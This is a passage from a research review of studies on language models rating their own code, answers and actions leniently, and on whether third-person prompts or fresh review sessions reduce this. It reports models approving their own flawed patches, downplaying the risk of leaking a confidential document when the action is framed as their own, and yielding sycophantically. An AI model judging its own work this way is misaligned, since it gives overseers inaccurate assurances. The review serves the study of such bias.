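An AUROC of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for code review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten newer models reviewed finished code without knowing who wrote it. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Calculated from the published figures, the AUROC of their accept-or-reject verdicts was at most about 0.58. That test was probably harder, because it paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. When reviewers can barely tell good code from bad in a neutral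 format, self-attribution can't make them much worse at it.

Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether to approve patches that contained planted flaws. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented it as the model's own. A moderate rise in ratings can have this effect if it moves many patches above the approval threshold.

In the computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of this research, describes a simpler case in which the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link. The models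 then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### The model's own patch or another model's

Models were most lenient towards patches that they had written and that the conversation presented as theirs. When Khullar and colleagues placed other models' patches in the assistant turn, the leniency usually shrank or disappeared, so the assistant turn alone does not explain it. In a discussion of the results, Khullar and colleagues also report that models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in the neutral format, so authorship alone does not explain it either.

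This is better evidence for premise 4 than the self-correction blind spot, because the errors Tsui planted were not the model's own in either turn. It also gives reason to distrust tests that use only fixed examples. In the correctness task, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats when the model rated another model's code. A developer who ran only that test would overestimate how accurately the model rates its own code. However, if the plot's caption is right, the 0.99 is from Claude Sonnet 4 and the lower figures are from GPT-5, so part of the difference could come from the change of rater.

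The pattern has exceptions. In some computer-use scenarios, models were more lenient towards actions they had not generated when the format attributed the actions to them. The results for fixed essays are harder to interpret. According to the text, when an essay appeared to be a model's own, the model's harm rating fell more often than it rose. But by the caption's definition, the table of average changes shows only three of the ten models favouring essays that appeared to be their own.

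Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model somehow recognises its own answer and that having produced the answer acts as a commitment. Their experiments do not show whether anything like commitment is involved. A model that has just written a patch has produced text to which it assigns high probability, based on its own interpretation of the request. A favourable rating may simply be the most likely continuation of that conversation.

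Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In the neutral format, Khullar and colleagues attributed the same flawed patches to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average scores typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Asking the model to judge "objectively" or "fairly" also changed little.

So stating who wrote the patch does not create the leniency in a new conversation. Such a statement might still reduce leniency in the conversation where the model wrote the patch, but this comparison did not test that. The previous-turn format is less encouraging for self-distancing, because the models were lenient even though the question asked about "the above patch" and never used the word "your".

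### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from that of people and other models with better than chance accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own writing rose or fell roughly in line with their accuracy, which suggested that they favour their own writing because they recognise it.

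*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* reports a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. Training a model to recognise its own writing tripled the rate at which it chose its own incorrect answer over another model's correct one. But this training may also change how a model judges style in general, so these experiments do not prove that models without it favour their own work because they recognise it.

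Familiarity could explain why a model favours its own writing even if it doesn't recognise the writing as its own. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, or low in perplexity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges gave low-perplexity texts higher scores than human evaluators did. The effect did not depend on who wrote the text, so a judge would favour its own writing just because that writing is predictable to it.

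The two explanations have different consequences for self-distancing. If a model rates a text leniently because it takes the text to be its own, a convincing statement that someone else wrote it might help. But if the model simply prefers the phrasing, attributing the text to someone else would not change that preference.

### Whether the preferred answer is better

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are correct. On tasks with checkable answers, correctness accounts for most of the self-preference of strong judges, according to research summarised in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Early studies that only counted how often a judge picked its own answers could not distinguish justified preference from bias.

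A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). On questions where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, they measured how strongly the judge preferred its own. Then they replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. Suppose a judge picks its own faulty code over correct code 50% of the time. If it also picks another model's faulty code over the correct code 45% of the time, only five percentage points of the apparent bias can come from the judge favoring its own work.

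Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. On the news summaries from the 2024 work on self-recognition, the bias reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to prefer an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Llama-3.3-70B was 23.3 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's, although this result is based on only 58 wrong answers. The model might have chosen its own answer because it still held the misconception that produced it. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they included only cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer.

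*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models favour their own answers over others of about equal quality. Two separate models scored the answers, and the researchers paired those whose scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then chose between its own answer and the one paired with it, in both orders. Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% from its choices between other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

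These numbers may include effects other than self-preference. If LongCat's answers had some appealing quality that the scoring missed, every judge, including LongCat, might choose them more often than the baseline. A baseline made from pairs of other models' answers does not correct for that.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed the effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

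The ranking scale limits what these figures can show about the best models. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its own ranking could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, also found a marked bias in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the strictest of three judges but was less strict with its own work by about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard.

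The medical results show that judges tend to agree with their own answers, but not that authorship is the reason. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it, and could later give high rankings to other answers that recommend it without favouring its own work. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is also unclear whether each judge overrated its own answers or the other seven judges underrated them.

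Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, five times the rate expected by chance. Seven models rated their own selections higher on average. Once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that much of the bias comes from style, although judging a set of story elements is quite different from checking an answer.

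### Attempts to reduce self-preference

The methods tried so far have had limited success. Instead of having models score each answer separately, Yang and colleagues had them choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This is meant to limit how much one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, influences the verdict. The method reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models that had a large bias to begin with.

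In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, asking judges to reason step by step before choosing gave inconsistent results and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. Removing the scoring criteria did not help in the medical study, where the average bias without them was 1.26 places.

Ansari and colleagues also told the judges which model had written each answer. If judges favoured an answer because they knew it was theirs, this should have made the bias stronger. Instead, the bias fell by 0.09 places, leaving about 92% of it, and the change was statistically significant for only one judge, Claude Opus 5. Most of the judges' preference for their own answers therefore did not depend on whether the prompt named the author, so changing the wording would probably do little to reduce it.

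### Results that do not fit an author effect

The leniency in ratings does not always extend to revision. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. Four models wrote texts that had to follow simple instructions, such as using only capital letters. A program identified drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a different model made the same decision in a new conversation.

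Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so the experiment detected no effect of authorship.

The comparison also changed both the authorship and the model. The author models from all four families rejected 13.7% to 17.5% of the edits, while the models compared with them rejected 8.8% to 43.6%. The negative average therefore depends heavily on how strict the other models were. A new conversation with the author model would have been a better control. All four models were mid-tier, because stronger ones make too few mistakes on these instructions.

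Even a perfect version of this experiment could be consistent with Khullar and colleagues' results. A model that is offered a specific edit only has to decide whether the edit is an improvement, not find the fault itself. It might overrate its draft when asked for a score and still accept a good correction. When models rejected a valid edit to their own drafts, 38 of their 39 explanations claimed that the edit was inadequate or broke something else. These explanations do not rule out bias, because they may not reflect what caused the decisions.

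An apparent author effect can also have another cause. In Arslan (2026), *Audit Without Verification*, six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, and Arslan inserted a fault at one of the steps. When a different company controlled each step, the agents seemed to excuse themselves. Those running on GPT-4.1 mini correctly located 37.2% of faults that began at another company but only 6.1% of those that began at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

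The difference disappeared once Arslan controlled for position. An agent at the faulty step sees the problem in the material that reaches it, so it blames an earlier step. When one company controlled the whole chain, so that agents had no other company to blame, accuracy one step after the fault still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault had entered. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same with one company as with three, for example 97.7% and 97.6%. Comparisons between a model's own work and others' work therefore have to hold position constant. Khullar and colleagues kept position in the conversation constant by placing different models' patches in the same assistant turn.

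A model's general strictness can affect its ratings more than any preference for its own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote research papers and reviewed all of them. Kimi Code was the most lenient reviewer, but it gave its own papers an average of 5.0, compared with 5.7 for Codex's and 6.2 for Claude Code's. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise found no sign that judges favoured their own model family when deciding whether a reviewer had detected a known error.

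### Why a model can correct well and rate leniently

Reasoning models had small blind spots on most of Tsui's planted errors, but extra reasoning did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's bias when it rated the risk of its own code. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning the model could use before giving its rating, and found that the bias weakened in some cases with longer reasoning. They suggest that extra reasoning puts more distance between the model's judgment and the way it originally produced the code.

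Part of the explanation may be that errors in a model's finished work, unlike planted ones, have already passed its own checks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that Claude Opus 4.7, at high reasoning effort, may already catch most of what a second reading could find. But this cannot be the whole explanation. The models rated the same patches lower in the neutral format, so they could evidently detect something wrong with them.

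The tasks also differ. In Tsui's test, rechecking was often enough, because a model that recalculates 1 + 1 gets an answer that contradicts the 3 already written. A model asked for a rating has already been told to check, but it still has to decide how much each doubt should count. It could notice the same weak point in a patch but take off four points in a new conversation and only one in the conversation where it wrote the patch. More reasoning would not necessarily correct this difference.

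No study here had the same reasoning models both correct and rate the same errors, so this explanation is untested. A study could test it by asking a model to list the faults in its patch before rating it, once in the conversation where it wrote the patch and once in a new one. If the lists matched but the ratings differed, the model would be finding the faults but discounting them, and a developer could rely on the list instead of the score. If the list were shorter in the original conversation, the bias would already be affecting the model's search for faults.

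## Third-person wording, assigned roles and authorship labels

Premise 5 is that third-person wording removes whatever makes a model lenient towards its own work. Khullar and colleagues' results gave little support to this premise, but their experiments were not designed to compare pronouns. Other researchers have changed the grammatical person, the assigned role or the stated author while keeping more of the prompt the same.

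### What the wording could act on

Self-distancing may work in people by calming them, loosening their attachment to their own side, making them think more abstractly or drawing their attention to other people's views. Third-person wording can help a model for the same reason only if something in the model plays a similar role.

There is little evidence that distancing has anything like a calming effect on models. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), researchers asked models how people would appraise emotional situations. When the wording changed from "Imagine you are a person who" to "Consider a person who", some models described the situations more mildly. Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, described situations involving boredom, contempt and guilt as less unfair. The effect varied between models, and judgments about imagined people don't show that a model reviewing its code is in an agitated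 state that distance could calm.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be, which resembles people's attachment to themselves. This preference could work against distanced self-talk, because a question like "Where did Claude go wrong?" might bring up favourable associations with the name if the model answering takes itself to be Claude.

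It is hard to see how prompting a model to think more abstractly would help it check code, because noticing that `lines[-n:]` fails when n is zero requires looking at one particular case. Perspective-taking is more promising. A model can write out a sceptical reader's objections, which then stay in its context for it to use.

### What "I" refers to

Distanced self-talk replaces the word "I", so its effect on a model may depend on what that word refers to, which depends partly on the prompt's formatting. *As a Language Model* (2026) gave eight chat models prompts that invited them to talk about themselves, with and without the chat template's control tokens. With the tokens, 53% of their answers contained a disclaimer about being a language model, and 1% described experiences as if the model had them. Without the tokens, the figures were 36% and 15%.

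Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for an internal mark that separates a model's own messages from everyone else's. They placed the same text in an assistant turn, a user turn and a system message, which usually holds the developer's instructions. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the other two. Seven of these models also identified the message as their own when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

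The mark depends on which turn the text appears in, not on who wrote it. It also seems to cause the tested models to identify the text as their own, because they almost stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the mark with values from the user-turn version.

This is a problem for premise 5, because asking "Is this code correct?" leaves the function in the assistant turn, so the mark remains. Chat models also process text from left to right, so a question that comes after the function cannot change how the model has already represented the function, only how it uses that representation.

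Wording placed before the text could have a larger effect, but perhaps not much larger. Li, Li and colleagues also changed one ordinary word in a sentence introducing the message. In the models that recognised their own messages, this typically shifted the predicted next tokens by only 8% as much as moving the message from the user turn to the assistant turn. "Your" may matter more than an ordinary word, but they did not test it. The 12 models without the mark may have no sense of ownership for new wording to weaken.

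### The "Andrew" prompt

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) took the idea for one experiment directly from Kross's research on self-talk. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* introduces their SYCON Bench, a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views whether or not they are right. One of their prompts begins, "You are Andrew. Andrew is an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning." In debates, the prompt also gives Andrew's stance, asks for "Andrew's opinion" on a question and tells the model to answer "using first-person pronoun as Andrew". The comparison prompt applies the same description to "you" instead of Andrew.

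For the debates, the researchers assigned each model a position on 100 controversial questions. After the model's first answer, the user disagreed four times without giving a reason. GPT-4o judged whether each reply still supported the assigned position. The score, called turn of flip, is the average number of turns a model held its position before first abandoning it. A model that never abandons its position scores 5, and one that fails to support it in the first reply scores 0.

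In another part of the test, the user's question contained a false assumption. Here the score is the number of turns for which the model kept rejecting the assumption while the user defended it. The table gives results for six of the eleven models, including the debate scores with an ordinary "You are a helpful assistant" prompt:

| Model | Debate, ordinary prompt | Debate, "you" | Debate, "Andrew" | False assumption, "you" | False assumption, "Andrew" |
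|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.83 | 3.30 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.74 | 3.08 | 3.43 |

In debates, nine of the eleven models kept their position longer when the prompt called them Andrew than when it called them "you". The paper reports an improvement of up to 63.8%, which is close to Gemma-2-9B's rise, but Qwen2.5-7B's score more than tripled. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, and OpenAI's o3-mini stayed at 4.95.

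The comparison with the "you" prompt also makes the Andrew prompt look better than it is. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost a full turn over the "you" prompt, but only because that prompt had made it give way sooner than the ordinary one did. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the Andrew prompt clearly helped only the four smallest models. The other seven changed by at most 0.27 turns, though several were already close to 5 and had little room to improve.

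We also can't tell whether the third-person wording was responsible for the gains. Andrew is not the model's own name, so the prompt assigns the model a character. It then has that character speak as "I", the pronoun that distanced self-talk avoids. A small model may simply stay in character better when the character has a name and an opinion. A prompt that began "You are Andrew" and used "you" throughout would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the third person.

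The false assumptions are a better test of premise 5, because here the model is either right or wrong. The Andrew prompt lowered the scores of nine models and raised those of two, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model. The models could have corrected many of their errors, but the new wording did not reliably get them to do so. When Hong and colleagues asked directly about assumptions that the models had initially let pass, the models identified between 51% and 75% of them as false. The study could still have missed a small effect, since GPT-4o agreed less closely with human judges on these replies than on the debates.

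### Firmness and accuracy

A model that defends an assigned position for five turns is firm, whether or not the position is right. To correct itself, a model has to be willing to give up a position when it is wrong. If the developer in our example replied "I don't agree" to the claim that the function works, a firmer model would be more likely to keep defending `lines[-n:]`.

Firmer wording can also help by stopping a model from abandoning right answers. Suppose a review corrects 30 wrong answers but spoils 36 right ones, a net loss of six. If firmer wording halved both numbers, the net loss would fall to three. That improvement would come from changing fewer answers, and the model would score higher still with no review at all.

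Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found much the same thing when they varied the viewpoint from which models judged arguments. They took posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and acknowledge the replies that change their minds. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models judged every reply twice, once while playing the person who wrote the post and once as an observer predicting that person's reaction.

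As observers, all eight wrongly accepted fewer unsuccessful replies and wrongly rejected more successful ones. As the writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. When it judged as an observer, these rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. The two error rates nearly swapped, and their total rose slightly, from 45.6% to 46.8%. Since half the replies were successful, the AUROC of its yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.54 to 0.53, both barely better than guessing.

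So taking an observer's view can greatly change a model's verdicts without making them more accurate. However, the opinions were other people's, and asking "Has this changed your view?" is different from asking "Would this have changed theirs?" Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the writer faces the argument directly and tends to give in to it, while an observer is under less pressure. Both positions differ from that of someone reviewing their own work.

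### Whose belief is in the third person

Putting the user's belief in the third person has a more useful effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, along with a statement that someone believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the belief more often when the user stated it directly ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to a third party ("they believe"). The difference averaged 13.6% and appeared in all seven models. The first-person wording also changed the activations in the models' final layers more than the third-person wording did. The believer's claimed level of expertise had little effect.

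This result may not be due to the third-person wording itself, because the two sentences also describe different people. "I believe" attributes the belief to the user, while "they believe" attributes it to someone outside the conversation. A tendency to please the user would apply less to an absent professor. In distanced self-talk, by contrast, "Chris" and "I" are the same person. The belief was also wrong every time, so any drop in agreement counted as an improvement. If the user had been right half the time, a model that gave less weight to the user's belief might not have scored any better.

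In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations that a narrator described. With first-person accounts, they sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 cases and against the narrator in 3. With third-person accounts, they sided with the narrator in 7 of 36 cases and against the narrator in 6. Differences this small could easily be chance, but they again suggest that third-person wording reduces agreement with the narrator. Because the situations were ambiguous, nobody could say which reading was correct.

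Other differences between prompts can also be mistaken for effects of grammatical person. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could detect "thoughts" inserted into its activations. The model seemed much better at this when the prompt described the thoughts as the model's own than as another system's. But the third-person prompt was longer, and shortening it sharply increased detection. A gap often remained, though the researchers were less confident in it than before.

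### Telling a model who wrote the answer

The simplest way to change a text's apparent authorship is to tell the model "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this." Khullar and colleagues found that such statements had little effect in a new conversation. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, then tested them on a much larger scale, with dozens of model versions. They measured how highly the models rated an answer and whether the models corrected it when it was wrong.

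The models rated an answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale, when the prompt called the answer their own than when it credited another model. This preference is tiny but probably real among the versions tested, since the interval around the estimate (0.058 to 0.157) excludes zero. Compared with answers that had no named author, the models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.06 higher and those credited to another model about 0.05 lower, so roughly half the gap may have come from marking down the other model.

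In the first test, all 34 versions with suitable data corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because of this ceiling effect, the test couldn't detect an advantage for either label.

A second test used 60 harder reasoning questions, which left more room for error. Satla and Nagaraj ran it on three groups of model versions and, for wrong answers, compared how often the models ended up with the right one:

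| Group | Accuracy with "your answer" minus accuracy with "another model's answer", in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 18 versions | +0.11 | −1.25 to 1.45 |
| 10 further versions | +1.48 | −0.99 to 4.25 |
| 13 further versions | +0.21 | −0.82 to 1.41 |

In these figures, the models corrected "their own" answers slightly more often than other answers, but the intervals include no difference.

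One comparison does support premise 5. In the first group, the models reached the right answer 1.43 percentage points less often when the prompt called the wrong answer their own than when it named no author (95% interval −2.81 to −0.08). This comparison is the closest to changing "your code" to "this code". However, it is one borderline result among many comparisons, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it. Even if it replicates, a developer who changed the wording would correct about one or two more errors in every hundred, before subtracting any right answers that the new wording made wrong.

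An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers supplied the answers, so a model told "you wrote this" had only the label as evidence of authorship. When a model has written the answer itself, a label crediting someone else conflicts with the answer's place in the assistant turn, its style and perhaps the model's stored reasoning. A false label could then have an even smaller effect, or a larger one because there is more leniency to remove.

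Changing the role of a message has a much larger effect than describing its author. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, changing the role raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. A developer who wants more distance would probably do better to put the text in a different message role than to reword the question.

### Who gets the blame

Stated roles influence a model more when it has to explain a failure. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of tasks that went wrong for unclear reasons. In one, someone asks an agent to "clean up the code", and the agent deletes unused functions. The failure could be blamed on the vague request or on the agent for not asking what it meant.

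Six models read each record twice, once as the actor and once as an observer, and had to blame either the agent or its circumstances. In the agent–agent records, the two readings differed only in their prompts. The actor's prompt stated that the interaction "was performed by YOU", and the observer's prompt described a reviewer looking at the work of "ANOTHER agent".

In the 100 records involving two agents, the models changed their verdict with the role in 26% to 39% of cases. In the 100 involving a person and an agent, they did so in 6% to 33% of cases, and three of the six models exceeded 20%. Some verdicts on ambiguous cases would probably change if a model simply answered the same prompt again, and there was no repeat run to measure this. But random changes should go equally in both directions, and these did not. GPT-5.1, for example, blamed circumstances as the actor but the agent as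 the observer in 23 of the two-agent cases, and did the reverse in only 3.

Li, Wu and colleagues call this a human-like actor-observer asymmetry. The comparison with people is weaker than the name suggests, since Malle's meta-analysis found almost no general asymmetry, although it did find one for failures. The models may also have responded to their assigned role, because a prompt that makes a model a reviewer gives it a reason to look for faults, no matter who it says did the work.

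Models blamed themselves less than they blamed others for the same events. This is consistent with premise 5 but does not establish it, because the records have no correct answer. An observer who blames the agent for deleting the functions is stricter than the actor, but we cannot tell whether the observer is right.

### Two viewpoints and a trained remedy

To measure accuracy, Li, Wu and colleagues built a second test from failures with a known cause. A system first retrieved evidence for a question about company finances or a database, and Qwen2.5-7B then used the evidence to answer. If necessary evidence was missing, the fault was external. If the evidence was sufficient and the answer was wrong, the fault was internal. Other cases had no fault. Models diagnosed each case either from a single view or from two opposed roles, a defensive executor and a critical observer. The table shows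 the percentage of correct diagnoses:

| Model | Finance, single view | Finance, dual view | Database, single view | Database, dual view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8 | 52.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 35.1 | 34.2 |

The second viewpoint helped Qwen3-30B-A3B with databases, but elsewhere the change was at most about three points, and GLM-4.6 got slightly worse on both tasks. Each dual-view figure covers both roles, so we can't tell whether the observer was more accurate than the executor. In a simulated negotiation, a model's profit fell from $157 without any reflection to $135 with a reviewer.

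The database results also suggest that the models were too harsh. According to the published counts, 65% of the database cases had no fault. If the accuracy figures cover all of these cases, as the description implies, a program that always answered "no fault" would have been more accurate than every model in the table. QwQ-32B, with an accuracy of 33.8% from a single view, must have found a fault in at least 48% of the sound answers. More distance is a poor way to improve a critic that already rejects so many sound answers.

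The researchers' remedy, ReTAS, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reach the same diagnosis from either role. In each training example, the model starts with the reaction its role encourages, such as blaming missing data when it is the executor. It then checks that reaction against the evidence and writes a conclusion that settles the conflict. GPT-5.1 wrote two examples for every question, one from each role, and both had to end with the same correct diagnosis. After the model learned from these examples, reinforcement learning rewarded it for following the three-step format, making the right diagnosis and giving the right final answer.

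Qwen3-4B initially diagnosed 51.2% of the finance cases correctly. Asking for the three steps without training raised its accuracy to 57.6%, and the full training raised it to 71.2%. The share of cases in which it blamed circumstances when acting as the executor but itself when acting as the observer fell from 22.7% with two roles to 14.1% with the three steps and 5.4% after training. It still gave different diagnoses in the two roles in 12.4% of the finance cases and 21.9% of the database cases.

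ReTAS was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same two sources, and the larger models were not, which partly explains its lead over them. Accuracy also improved without a reduction in bias. When the researchers left out the reward for the right diagnosis, the trained model was still 65.5% accurate, well above the untrained version with three steps, even though its bias was slightly higher at 16.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than a more neutral viewpoint.

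ReTAS also has a different aim. A self-distancing prompt is meant to make the model prefer the observer's view, while ReTAS treats the observer's first reaction as a bias too and makes the model check both reactions against the evidence.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared how well models check their own natural mistakes under third-person wording and under first- or second-person wording. The closest experiment, in *Walking in Others’ Shoes* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), concerns offensive language instead of errors. Models such as ChatGPT completed sentences that tended to draw out toxic or biased text. A further prompt told the model to treat its response as "a comment" that would appear somewhere public, and to imagine five different audiences. The model described how each audience would feel, or how it would feel in their place, and then revised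 the text.

The revisions reduced toxicity by up to 89% and bias by up to 73%, and worked better than a plain request to revise. The models kept their identity and looked at their own text from other people's perspectives, so this is much closer to self-distancing than the Andrew prompt. But the audiences also gave the model five sets of specific complaints to act on. Calling the text "a comment" was a small part of the procedure, and the experiment did not test it separately. Imagining a hurt reader is a natural way to find an insult, but it is less likely to reveal a technical detail such as how Python handles −0.

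A direct test would take few resources. Researchers would have a model answer questions with known answers, then end copies of each conversation with "Is your answer correct?", "Is this answer correct?" or a version that uses the model's name. The requests should be equally long and sceptical, and repeating one of them unchanged would show how much the verdicts vary by chance. If premise 5 is right, the second and third requests should produce a higher recovery rate without a matching rise in the harm rate. None of the experiments on pronouns, roles or labels has shown that pattern, and their clearest effects were changes in how readily models agree, resist or assign blame.

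## Reviewing in a fresh session, with another model or from a restated problem

Opening a new session removes the earlier conversation from the critic's context, and using a different model replaces the critic. In a study by Khullar and colleagues, models rated failing patches lower in a new conversation, but developers usually need a list of faults more than a score.

### Four reviews of the same work

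In *Cross-Context Review*, published in March 2026 and since revised, Song Tae-Eun asked Claude Opus 4.6 for such lists. The model had written 30 artefacts in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total. For example, Song changed a function that counts business days so that it excluded Sundays but not Saturdays.

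Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a text contains five planted errors and a review reports four faults, two of them real, the review has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. Reporting everything that looks slightly odd raises recall but lowers precision, so F1 penalises critics that report faults indiscriminately.

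The table gives averages for the four conditions. A subagent is a separate session that an agent starts for a single task. Song calculated F1 for each artefact before averaging, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
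| Subagent | The original request and the artefact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

After the revision, the fresh session's lead was still significant only over the second same-session review (p = 0.004 across three runs, after correction for multiple comparisons). Its leads over the subagent (p = 0.057) and the single same-session review (p = 0.26) were not significant.

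In the first version, Song claimed all three advantages but tested only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. In the next two runs, the fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7% and did not come first in either. Song also withdrew the claims that it did better on particular kinds of error.

The revised result depends on excluding one run. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them, and removed the run. It was that condition's weakest run, and including it would have made all three advantages significant. Song has no raw output for the other runs either, so they are also unverified.

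This experiment therefore gives developers little guidance on where to ask for a first review. For a second review, a fresh session looks better, but language may explain part of the difference, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English. English may have helped the model reason, but Song's program matched the reported faults against Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

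Planted errors also make this a weak test of why a fresh session might help. They were added after each function was written, so the original conversation did not contain the reasoning behind them. Starting afresh therefore removed less misleading context than it would have with natural errors.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same artefacts to test whether more reviewing helps. One fresh review scored an F1 of 0.376, higher than before because Song had improved the matching program. Adding the findings of a second, independent fresh review raised recall from 0.53 to 0.62 but cut precision from 0.30 to 0.17, and F1 fell to 0.263. Part of the fall occurred because repeated findings counted against precision. With the repeats removed, F1 calculated from the averages is about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 for two, so the second review still lowered it. Keeping only the faults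 reported by at least two of three fresh reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, slightly better than the 0.376 for a single review.

### How an earlier conversation could bias a review

Song offers several reasons why the original conversation might mislead a reviewer. The model may anchor on its first answer, which pulls later judgments towards it. It may also carry over an assumption it made while writing. The length of the conversation may be a problem too. Song estimates that a typical working session uses more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review.

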